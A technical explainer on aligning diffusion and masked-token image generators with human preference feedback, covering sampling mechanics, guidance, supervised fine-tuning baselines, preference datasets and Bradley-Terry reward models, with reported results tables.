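# Aligning diffusion and masked-token image generators with human preference feedback: methods, evaluation and gains over supervised fine-tuning

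## How the two kinds of image generator work, and what preference tuning changes

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large collection of captioned images, so that its output comes to resemble the collection. The resulting base model may produce technically sound pictures that still omit a detail of the prompt or miss the look the user had in mind. Preference tuning is further training meant to correct these failures. People judge pictures, and developers use the judgements to change the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

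Preference tuning began with language models and is still new for image generators. In the revised version of their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) counted studies of such tuning on Google Scholar in July 2025. They found that 98% dealt with language models and 2% with diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator. Search counts are rough, but an imbalance this large helps explain why so many image methods are adapted from language-model ones. Well-known image generators already use preference tuning. According to the survey, for example, Stable Diffusion 3's developers tuned its large base models on human comparisons.

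How preference tuning can change a generator depends on how it makes images. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it, while masked-token generators start from an empty grid and fill it with image tokens.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe. Take a training image $x_0$, draw random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size (independent numbers from a bell curve), and mix the two:

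$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The noise level $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000. The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_1$ looks like the original photograph and $x_{1000}$ like television static.

The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and its output is an estimate of the noise. In a text-to-image model it receives the prompt $c$ as well; the networks of 2020 drew faces and churches with no prompt at all. The training loss is the squared error of the estimate:

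$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, noise levels and noise samples. Each training step picks one of each at random, mixes the noise into the image at that level, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's estimate closer to the noise that was added.

To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and works down through the levels. At each one it subtracts a portion of the estimated noise, rescales, and adds a little fresh noise $z$:

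$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\Big) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the share of signal that survives one level of noising, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these shares up to level $t$, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise, which is zero at the last step. The sampler takes small steps because its early estimates are blurry. When the input is nearly pure static, almost any picture could lie underneath, and the estimate with the lowest squared error corresponds to an average of them all. Removing a little noise narrows the possibilities, so the next estimate is sharper.

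Ho and colleagues used all 1,000 steps. Samplers now need far fewer. A common setting is 50 for Stable Diffusion XL, an open model used in many tuning experiments. Most current systems also save computation by running the whole process on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder turns back into pixels at the end.

In its simplest form, described in *Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025), flow matching mixes image and noise along a straight line and trains the network, again with a squared error, to predict the difference between the two. Sampling then follows the predicted direction from noise to image by solving a differential equation, without adding fresh noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats diffusion and flow matching as views of one process, so flow-matching models count as diffusion models here.

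### Masked-token generators

A masked-token generator works on a grid of whole numbers rather than on pixels or continuous noise. A separate network, the tokeniser, translates between the grid and the picture.

The tokeniser has an encoder, a decoder and a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors. The encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector, which the tokeniser replaces with the nearest entry in the codebook. The decoder rebuilds the image from these entries. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes a training loss that penalises both the difference between the original and rebuilt images and the distance between the encoder's vectors and the entries that replaced them. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so training copies the gradient from the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output, as if the replacement had not happened.

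The tokeniser turns an image into a list of codebook entry numbers, called tokens. In *MaskGIT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the codebook had 1,024 entries and the tokeniser shrank each side of the image by a factor of 16, so a 256-by-256-pixel image became a 16-by-16 grid of 256 tokens. *Muse* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the design to text prompts with a codebook of 8,192 entries, and found no gain from a larger one.

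The generator proper is a transformer, the same kind of network that language models use, except that every position can draw on every other position in the grid. Developers train it by hiding a random share of an image's tokens behind a placeholder and having it predict them from those still visible. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct tokens, summed over the hidden positions $H$:

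$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i \in H}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid \text{visible tokens}, c)$$

The share of tokens hidden during training varies between examples, because the network must handle grids ranging from empty to nearly full at generation time. In Muse, this share averaged 64%.

Generation starts with every token hidden and repeats one loop. The network outputs, for all hidden positions at once, a probability for each codebook entry. The sampler draws one token per hidden position and records the probability of the token drawn as its confidence. It keeps the most confident draws for good and hides the rest again. A schedule fixes in advance how many tokens remain hidden after each round. MaskGIT's default is a cosine: with $N$ tokens and $T$ rounds, the number still hidden after round $t$ is

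$$n = \Big\lceil N\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\Big)\Big\rceil$$

Suppose a sampler fills a 3 by 3 grid of tokens in three rounds for the prompt "a red kite in a blue sky". All nine positions start hidden. In round one the sampler draws nine tokens, but the formula leaves 9 × 0.866, rounded up to 8, hidden, so the sampler keeps only the most confident draw. This might be a patch of plain blue in a corner, which is easy to predict. The sampler discards the other eight draws, even if one was a good piece of kite. In round two the network predicts the eight hidden positions again, now with the blue corner visible. The formula leaves 9 × 0.5, rounded up to 5, hidden, so the sampler keeps the three most confident draws, perhaps more sky and the middle of the kite. In round three the network predicts the last five positions with the four earlier tokens visible, and the sampler keeps all five draws.

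| Round | Hidden at the start | Tokens drawn | Kept | Hidden again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The sampler made 22 draws to place nine tokens and discarded the other 13 draws, which matters a good deal for tuning.

The sampler starts slowly because tokens drawn in the same round are chosen independently, so two neighbouring patches might show the edge of the kite at different angles. In early rounds, when little of the image is visible, it keeps only the few most probable tokens. Practical versions also add some randomness to the choice of which tokens to keep, and reduce it over the rounds, to keep the pictures varied.

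Masked-token generators are faster than models that write one token at a time. MaskGIT fills 256 tokens in 8 rounds instead of 256 steps, and ran 30 to 64 times faster in Chang and colleagues' timings. With the cosine schedule, its image quality peaked at between 8 and 12 rounds and then fell. Muse uses 24 rounds for its 256 tokens.

### Guidance changes the picture without any training

Both kinds of generator come with a setting that alters the output, and the scores it earns, while the weights stay as they are. This is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, developers blank out the prompt for a random share of examples (10% in Muse), so that one network learns to predict both with a prompt and without. At each sampling step the sampler runs the network both ways and pushes the result beyond the prompted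 prediction, away from the unprompted one:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + \omega\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

The guidance scale $\omega$ sets how far the formula moves from the unprompted prediction toward the prompted one, and beyond it when $\omega > 1$. At $\omega = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. Ho and Salimans used $w = \omega - 1$ instead, and both conventions are in use, so a published scale of 4 can mean $\omega = 4$ or $\omega = 5$. Masked-token generators apply the formula to the raw scores behind the token probabilities. Muse raises the scale gradually over the rounds, which leaves the early tokens freer to vary.

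Higher guidance makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. It also changes the automatic scores that much of the tuning literature relies on. *Guidance Matters* (February 2026) tested this with Stable Diffusion XL on the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", using HPS v2, a reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons to score an image for its prompt. As the guidance scale went from 5.5 to 10, 15 and 20, the HPS v2 score rose from 31.45 to 32.23, 32.57 and 32.60, even though the images had begun to degrade at the top of that range. Over a set of prompts, scores also rose on most of the measures the study tried. The exceptions were PickScore, another reward model, and a predictor of aesthetic quality.

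The study then tested eight variants of guidance, seven of them from earlier papers. It estimated how much plain guidance each variant amounted to, then compared the variant with plain guidance at that strength. Judged by reward models, the variants' win rates fell sharply once the strengths matched. The study designed the eighth variant, which blanks out random words of the prompt, to show that a method can raise the scores without making better pictures. The study did not test tuned models, but its results strongly suggest that if a tuned model and its base model run at different guidance scales, or if the base model's scale was never adjusted, part of the reported gain may be achievable by changing the base model's scale, without preference tuning.

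### What the training loss leaves out

Neither training loss includes a human judgement. The diffusion loss averages over the whole training set, weighting a blurred snapshot as much as a fine photograph, so a network that minimised it perfectly would reproduce the training set in its original proportions. The loss is also computed at one noise level at a time and never scores a finished picture.

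There is evidence that a model with a better loss can produce worse-looking pictures. Ho and colleagues trained the same design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with the exact likelihood objective and with the simplified squared error above. The exact objective gave the better likelihood, at most 3.70 bits per colour value against 3.75. The simplified one gave far better images, with an FID of 3.17 against 13.51. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, so lower is better. They found that most of the bits described details too fine for anyone to notice.

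MaskGIT's experiments with schedules show something similar. A logarithmic schedule reached the lowest loss, 3.08, but the worst FID, 29.17, while the cosine schedule had a loss of 4.22 and an FID of 6.06. This comparison is less clean because the schedule also sets how many tokens are hidden during training, and fewer hidden tokens are easier to predict. FID, too, measures likeness to a collection, in this case real photographs, rather than human preference.

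### From human judgement to changed weights

Developers have three routes for getting people's judgements into the weights.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training the generator with its ordinary loss, but on a smaller set of pictures that people, or a reward model standing in for them, rated highly. This set includes no examples of what to avoid.

Image generators can learn from comparisons. People see two pictures for the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and training then makes the preferred picture more probable relative to the other. The best-known version of this method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model also learns from the rejected picture, but the pairs are usually a fixed set, often produced by other models.

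Or they can maximise a score. A reward model $r$ learns from the comparisons, usually under the assumption that the chance of a person preferring picture A to picture B is $1/(1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))})$. A gap of 1 in the score then means that about 73% of choices go to A. The generator makes fresh pictures, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. As Liu and colleagues present it, the goal is

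$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the generator before tuning. The optimal model gives each picture its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Suppose the reference model produces two pictures equally often and their scores differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal model produces the higher-scoring picture 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so the other picture almost never appears. A weak penalty therefore reduces variety and makes errors in the reward model more harmful.

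This is close to what guidance does. Ho and Salimans describe the older form of guidance, which used a separate classifier, as multiplying each picture's probability by a power of the classifier's probability for its label. Classifier-free guidance only approximates that, but both it and preference tuning reweight the pictures the base model would draw. Either can raise the score from a reward model that favours saturated colour.

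Preference tuning usually changes only the main network and leaves the sampling loop, the text encoder and the tokeniser or decoder unchanged. No amount of it, therefore, is likely to fix a defect in the decoder. When Muse's developers wanted sharper fine detail, they enlarged and retrained the decoder and left the transformers frozen.

Maximising a score with reinforcement learning also needs a quantity that the two kinds of generator do not supply equally well: the probability of each step the sampler took. Training compares that probability under the new weights and the old, and raises it for steps that led to high-scoring pictures. A diffusion step has a simple one. The next image is a Gaussian draw around a mean $\mu_\theta$, which the network's estimate determines, so up to a constant

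$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

(A flow-matching sampler that adds no fresh noise has no such spread, and someone has to put randomness back in first.)

The probability of a masked-token step is less obvious. In round one of the kite example, the sampler drew nine tokens and kept one. Multiplying all nine probabilities counts eight draws that had no effect on the picture, and many different sets of discarded draws would have led to the same grid. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models*, first tried this product on a masked-token generator called Show-o, but the results were poor, so they redefined the probability of a step.

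## Train a supervised baseline first

Supervised fine-tuning reuses the pretraining loss and does not require the probability of each sampling step, so the same procedure works for both diffusion models and masked-token generators.

Developers often run supervised fine-tuning before any preference tuning. Lai and colleagues describe the standard sequence, which comes from language models, as supervised fine-tuning, then reward model training, then reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that uses the supervised model as the reference $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

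The supervised model also matters as a comparison. Preference tuning gives a generator new pictures to train on as well as judgements about them, and the pictures alone can improve it, especially if a better model made them. Comparing the tuned model only with the base model credits the preference method with both effects. A supervised model trained on the same pictures shows how much of the gain is possible without the judgements. That share can differ between base models. In *Diffusion-RPO* (2024), which introduced a method for tuning on preference data, supervised fine-tuning brought Stable Diffusion 1.5 close to the preference-tuned version but made the larger Stable Diffusion XL worse.

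None of the four common versions of supervised fine-tuning trains the model away from a rejected picture. The main studies of them date from 2023, so their win rates measure how much the base models of that time gained. A current model may gain more or less.

### Training on hand-picked pictures

The simplest supervised baseline is to continue training the model on a small set of very good pictures chosen by people. Dai, Hou and colleagues at Meta did this in *Emu* (2023), starting with a diffusion model pretrained on 1.1 billion captioned images. Automatic filters cut a pool of billions of images to 200,000, using signals such as predicted aesthetic quality, the match between image and caption, and the number of likes. Trained annotators reduced these to 20,000, and specialists who knew the principles of photography picked the best 2,000 based on composition, lighting, colour and background.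 The team then wrote a caption for each by hand.

Dai and colleagues trained for at most 15,000 steps on batches of 64 images, or about 480 passes through the set. They stopped there, although the loss was still falling, because longer training on so few images made the model overfit and generate a narrower range of subjects.

Five annotators judged each pair of pictures for visual appeal without seeing the prompt. On PartiPrompts, a public set of 1,600 test prompts, they preferred the tuned model 82.9% of the time and the base model 15.4%, with ties making up the rest. On 2,100 prompts based on real users' requests, the split was 91.2% to 7.9%. The tuned model also matched the prompt better, by 36.7% to 21.0% on PartiPrompts. Dai and colleagues suspect that the hand-written captions improved prompt matching, since web captions are often inaccurate.

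Fine-tuning on only 100 pictures raised the base model's win rate against Stable Diffusion XL on visual appeal from 24.8% to 60.3%. The win rate was 63.2% with 1,000 pictures and 67.0% with 2,000. However, fine-tuning also used a larger noise offset than pretraining (0.1 instead of 0.02), which shifts the noise across the whole image and makes high-contrast pictures easier to produce. The experiments varied only the number of pictures, so some of the gain at 100 may come from the offset.

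Dai and colleagues' explanation is that a strong base model can already draw beautiful pictures but does not do so reliably, and that tuning narrows its output to the better part of its range. If so, this kind of training cannot teach the model to draw an object it failed to learn in pretraining. Tuning also passes on the taste of the people who chose the training images. Meta told annotators to favour vivid colours and strong contrast and to avoid monochrome images.

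The method works on masked-token generators too. Dai and colleagues trained a model similar to Muse from scratch and tuned it on 2,000 images. On a random third of PartiPrompts, annotators preferred the tuned version for both visual appeal and how well it matched the prompt.

Meta kept its 2,000 images private. Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) released *Alchemist*, a public set of 3,350 images filtered from about 10 billion on the web. For the last filtering step, they gave a diffusion model a prompt full of words such as "artistic" and "complex", and measured how strongly each image activated the layers that link those words to the picture. They used only the measurements that best separated good images from poor ones in a sample of 1,000 that they had scored by hand. A captioning model then wrote new captions in the style of an ordinary user's prompt.

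They tuned five versions of Stable Diffusion on this set, and three expert annotators compared each with its base model. The tuned models had win rates of 57% to 69% on aesthetic quality and 67% to 81% on richness of detail. Most showed no significant change in prompt match. On freedom from defects, win rates ranged from 41% to 56%. The largest model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, had the lowest, as annotators tended to find more faults in its tuned images than in the base model's.

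### Training on the winners of preference pairs

Developers who have preference pairs can discard the rejected picture in each and train on the preferred one with the ordinary loss. This is the closest control for DPO because both methods can use the same pairs, so the difference between the two models shows what the rejected pictures added.

Suppose a person compares two portraits with the same lighting and pose, and rejects the one with a six-fingered hand. DPO trains on the difference between the portraits, which is mostly the hand. Winner-only training uses the preferred portrait as an ordinary example, in which the hand counts no more than the lighting. It also weights all winners equally, so if both images in a pair are poor, the model still learns to imitate the better one.

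What a model learns from preferred images depends on which generators made them. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports that the images in Pick-a-Pic V2, a public set of preference pairs, came from a test version of Stable Diffusion XL and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the preferred images therefore largely means copying better generators. For Stable Diffusion XL, some of the preferred images come from a weaker model and the rest from an earlier version of itself. This may be why supervised fine-tuning has helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 and harmed Stable Diffusion XL.

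The same 2025 study included a supervised baseline for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but none for Stable Diffusion XL, so its results don't show how much training on the winners alone would have achieved for the larger model.

### Weighting pictures by a learned reward

The third version trains on all the images but gives the better ones more weight. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu et al., 2023) used it to improve how well Stable Diffusion 1.5 follows simple prompts.

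The dataset contained some 27,500 images generated from about 2,700 prompts that combined an object with a colour, a number or a background, such as "two green dogs in a city". Labellers marked each image good or bad according to whether it matched its prompt, and 46.5% were good overall. The base model handled colours well, with 70.4% of images marked good, but only 34.4% were good for prompts about number.

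Next they trained a small network to predict the label, 1 for good and 0 for bad, from the image and the prompt. Its output $r(c,x)$ lies between 0 and 1. They also trained it to pick out the true prompt from altered ones, such as "blue dog" for a picture of a red dog. The network agreed with human raters about 80% of the time on prompts about objects absent from the labelled set.

Finally, they tuned the generator with a weighted version of its ordinary loss:

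$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[-r(c,x)\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big]$$

The first term is the loss on images the base model generated, with each image weighted by its predicted score. In a diffusion model, the usual squared error replaces $-\log p_\theta$. The second term, scaled by $\lambda$, is the ordinary loss on 625,000 captioned web images, and it keeps the model from losing its ability to produce natural-looking images.

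The first term alone is lowest when the model's probability for each picture is proportional to the base model's probability times $r$. Suppose a third of the base model's pictures for "five dogs" show five dogs, and the reward is 0.9 for those and 0.1 for the others. A model that minimizes this term would then show five dogs in $0.3/(0.3+0.067)$, or 82%, of its pictures. Since $r$ is never negative, even a picture with a score of 0.1 still pushes the model slightly towards producing it, so bad pictures become rarer only because good ones take a larger share.

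Lee and colleagues tested the tuned model against the original on 120 prompts, with nine raters for each comparison. In 50% of comparisons, at least seven raters found that the tuned model matched the prompt better. The original model had slightly better image quality. Some of the tuned model's images were oversaturated or repeated the same object, and its images for a given prompt sometimes varied less. Labellers had judged mainly whether an image matched the prompt, so an oversaturated image that matched it could still be labelled good.

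The choice of training data strongly affected this trade-off. The 16,000 unlabelled images used to train the second and third tuned models below also came from the base model, and the reward network scored them.

| Model | FID (lower is better) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Tuned on labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| With unlabelled images added | 21.02 | 0.79 |
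| With pretraining images added as well | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Including the pretraining images left the reward unchanged but lowered FID from 21.02 to 16.76, so the reward alone would not have shown their benefit.

Lee and colleagues also tried using the reward model without tuning the generator. They generated 16 images per prompt with the original model and kept the four with the highest scores. In 46% of comparisons with four random images from the same model, at least two-thirds of the raters preferred the selected images for prompt match, and image quality did not suffer. Compared directly with selection, the tuned model won 20% of comparisons on prompt match by the same margin and lost 10%, but on image quality it won 3% and lost 20%. Selection generates four images for each one it delivers, every time someone uses the model. It is still a useful second baseline for any method that has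 a reward model, because it shows how much the reward model can improve results while the generator's weights stay fixed.

### Learning from the model's own best pictures

The fourth version uses that selection for training. The model generates several images per prompt and trains on the ones a scorer rates best. Two 2023 studies applied this to Muse, the masked-token generator described earlier.

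In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) trained a scorer on human ratings of generated images. One of its scores is for plausibility, which falls when an image contains distorted bodies or impossible objects. They used a language model to write 12,564 prompts from five examples, then had Muse generate eight images for each prompt, about 100,000 in all. For each prompt, they kept the image with the highest plausibility score if that score was above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they fine-tuned Muse on the images they kept.

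To measure the gain, six annotators compared the plausibility of images that the original and tuned Muse generated for 100 new prompts. They did not know which model had made each image.

| Judgement of the tuned model | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 21.5% |
| Slightly better | 30.3% |
| About the same | 31.3% |
| Slightly worse | 12.7% |
| Significantly worse | 4.2% |

The tuned model was better in about 52% of answers and worse in about 17%. The scorer was trained on images from Stable Diffusion variants, so its judgements carried over to a different kind of generator. However, the test measured only plausibility, which the scorer had selected for, so it would not have revealed a loss of variety or prompt match. It also did not include a version of Muse tuned on randomly chosen samples, which would have separated the effect of the scorer from that of further training.

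The method only loosely resembles DPO, though Liang and colleagues call it a simplified form of it. The loss ignores the other seven images, so the model receives no signal about what was wrong with them. The threshold also removes every prompt for which none of the eight images was good enough, so Muse learned nothing from the prompts it handled worst.

In *StyleDrop*, Sohn, Ruiz and colleagues (2023) aimed to make Muse copy the style of a single reference picture, such as a watercolour of a house, and apply it to any subject. They froze Muse and trained only small added layers, called adapters, with the ordinary masked-token loss. The adapters held less than 1% of the model's parameters.

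Sohn and colleagues first trained an adapter on only the reference picture for 1,000 steps. The model learned the style but sometimes copied the content too, putting a similar house behind unrelated subjects. Other pictures from the same model had the right style and no house, so the researchers generated 64 images for each of 30 prompts, and a person picked about ten good ones in around three minutes. They then trained a new adapter on these, also for 1,000 steps and with the same loss.

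The second round reduced the copying. Across six styles, the average match between picture and prompt, measured with the image-text model CLIP, rose from 0.313 to 0.322, about the level of the untuned Muse (0.323). Similarity to the reference style fell from 0.705 to 0.694. Raters preferred the first-round model's style in 62% of comparisons and the second-round model's in 30%, while most comparisons of prompt match were ties. Sohn and colleagues attribute the loss of style to the selected pictures, which may depart slightly from the reference. The automatic style score is also imperfect, because copying a house from the reference raises it.

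StyleDrop included a random control in a test on a 3D-rendering style. The prompt-match score was 0.303 after the first round of training. It rose to 0.322 after a second round on randomly chosen samples, and to 0.328 when a person chose them. Choosing by CLIP score gave the highest result, 0.339, as expected when the same model selects the samples and measures the result. Most of the gain with human selection therefore seems to come from doing any second round on the model's own output, probably because ten varied pictures are harder to memorise than one. Human selection still made a visible difference, as the model trained on random samples drew a banana with arms and legs, carried over from the woman in the reference picture.

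Human selection mattered more for fine distinctions of style. Four drawings by one designer differed in details such as colour gradation and the sharpness of corners. Two further rounds of human selection, starting from these drawings, produced models that reproduced those details.

### Giving the baseline a fair chance

A supervised baseline is easy to train badly, and a bad one makes any preference method look good. Startsev and colleagues offer a useful procedure. For each combination of model and dataset, they searched separately for the best learning rate, number of training steps and weight-averaging rate. They chose the best version on 128 validation prompts and reported results on 500 others. They also fine-tuned every model on a control set of the same size, 3,350 images from a public collection that had scored well on an automatic measure of aesthetic quality.

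Tuning on the control images had very different effects on different models. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average score from ImageReward, another reward model, was 0.02 before tuning, 0.32 after tuning on the control images and 0.38 after tuning on Alchemist, so ordinary public images accounted for most of the gain. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the control images lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.87, while Alchemist raised it to 1.07. A preference method that left this model unchanged would therefore beat the baseline tuned on the control images but not the one tuned on Alchemist.

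For a fair comparison, the supervised run therefore needs as thorough a search over training settings as the preference method. The comparison should also include the base model, in case supervised training made it worse. All the models should use guidance scales chosen in the same way, since guidance alone can change the scores. A claim that preference information helped also requires a supervised run trained on the preferred images from the same pairs. Supervised training on a better outside dataset, such as Alchemist, instead tests whether collecting preferences was worth the effort.

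## Collect preferences and choose a reward signal

Preference methods need data on what people rejected as well as what they liked. Developers collect these judgements from hired raters or from users of image generators, and many then train a reward model to score images that nobody has judged.

### What raters record

The simplest way to collect preferences is to have people label each image good or bad, as Lee and colleagues did, but these labels don't show which of two good images is better. Having people choose between two images for the same prompt provides that information, and they don't have to decide how good an image must be to count as "good".

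*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices through a public web app. A user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user keeps choosing until they change the prompt. In a pilot, the team also tried showing four images at a time and pairs without a tie option. Users were more engaged and agreed with one another more with pairs that allowed ties.

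Rankings produce more comparisons for the same effort. For *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), hired annotators rated each image for prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine images made for each prompt. Ranking four images yields six pairs. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports 798,090 choices in its dataset, HPD v2, of which 645,090 come from 107,515 four-image rankings. The six pairs in a ranking are not separate judgements, so the total overstates how much judging people did.

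A choice between two images doesn't show why the annotator made it, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, built the MHP dataset by asking annotators to score both images in a pair from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, prompt match and overall quality. Liang and colleagues collected more detailed feedback in RichHF-18K, the dataset used to train the plausibility scorer they used on Muse. Three annotators per image clicked on the places that looked distorted or contradicted the prompt, marked the prompt words the image had missed, and gave four scores from 1 to 5. Each click covers a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image height, and averaging the three annotators' discs gives a heat map of the faults.

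| Dataset | Size | Where the images come from | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, first version | 583,747 training pairs | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, variants of Stable Diffusion XL | 4,375 users of the web app |
| ImageReward's data | 136,892 pairs | DiffusionDB, a public collection of users' prompts and images | Annotators from a data-labelling company |
| HPD v2 | 798,090 pairs | Nine generators, plus photographs | 57 contractors, including seven quality checkers |
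| MHP | 918,315 pairs | Nine generators | 198 crowd workers, including 28 inspectors |
| HPDv3 | 1.17 million pairs | 16 generators, plus photographs | 9 to 19 raters per pair; Midjourney users for part of the data |
| RichHF-18K | About 18,000 images | Pick-a-Pic | Three annotators per image |

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces HPDv3, which adds images from newer generators, such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, and about 58,000 high-quality photographs as examples of the highest quality. Older datasets cover only generators from 2023 or earlier. Companies hold more recent data. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users compare the output of two models blind. The votes date from April 2025 to June 2026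 and cover more than 100 models.

Some prompts and artist names are also overrepresented. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic use a prompt that occurs more than 50 times. About 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB name one artist, Greg Rutkowski, so Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite these prompts as plain sentences before generating images.

### Turning choices into scores

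Most reward models are based on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which follows from one assumption, that odds multiply. If people choose picture A over picture B three times in four, A's odds against B are 3 to 1. If B's odds against C are 2 to 1, then under this assumption A's odds against C are 6 to 1.

Write $O(A,B)$ for the odds of A against B. Choose any picture $Z$ as a yardstick and define the score of each picture as the logarithm of its odds against $Z$, so that $r(A) = \ln O(A,Z)$. Since odds multiply,

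$$O(A,B) = O(A,Z)\,O(Z,B) = \frac{O(A,Z)}{O(B,Z)} = e^{r(A)-r(B)}$$

Odds of $O$ to 1 correspond to a probability of $O/(1+O)$, which gives the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$$

A score gap of 1 means odds of $e$, or 2.72, to 1, which gives the earlier figure of 73% (2.72/3.72). If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A leads C by 2 and should beat C 88% of the time.

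The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every picture for one prompt leaves them unchanged. Training a reward model only on pairs with the same prompt therefore provides no direct information about whether a castle picture that scores 0.8 is better than a dog picture that scores 0.6.

To train the reward model, developers replace the table of scores with a network $r_\phi(c,x)$ that reads the prompt and the picture. They minimise the negative log-probability of the choices people made, where $x_w$ is the winner and $x_l$ the loser:

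$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(c,x_w)-r_\phi(c,x_l)\big)$$

Suppose the network scores the winner 0.2 and the loser 0.5. It then gives the person's actual choice a 43% probability, and the loss is 0.85. The gradient raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, each in proportion to the 57% probability given to the wrong choice. Once the winner leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 and that probability is 27%, so pairs have less influence as the network ranks them correctly by a wider margin. For a tie, Kirstain and colleagues set the target at 50% for each picture, which pulls the two scores together. They also gave frequent prompts less weight.

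Their model, PickScore, is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, which compares a text and an image by turning each into a vector. HPS and HPS v2 are also fine-tuned from CLIP, while ImageReward starts from BLIP, another image-text network. HPSv3 starts from Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model (a language model that also reads images). HPSv3 outputs a mean and a spread for each score, and Ma and colleagues average the Bradley-Terry probability over both images' spreads so that doubtful labels affect training less. This raised accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test pairs from 70.6% to 72.8%, but on HPDv3 only from 76.3% to 76.9%. The starting network mattered far more, as CLIP trained on the same data reached 63.5% on HPDv3.

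### How well the scores predict held-out choices

The usual test of a reward model is the share of unseen pairs in which it gives the higher score to the picture that people chose. Ma and colleagues published this comparison:

| Signal | HPDv3 pairs | HPD v2 pairs | Pick-a-Pic pairs | ImageReward pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 48.6% | 65.1% | 60.8% | 57.1% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 59.9% | 76.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
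| ImageReward | 58.6% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| HPS | 63.8% | 77.6% | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| HPS v2 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| MPS (trained on MHP) | 64.3% | 83.5% | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 72.8% | 66.8% |

Random guessing can score above 50%. The figures for five of the signals in the Pick-a-Pic column come from Kirstain and colleagues, who gave half a point when either the label or the prediction, but not both, was a tie. Random guessing scored 56.8% under that rule, so the aesthetic predictor did no better than chance.

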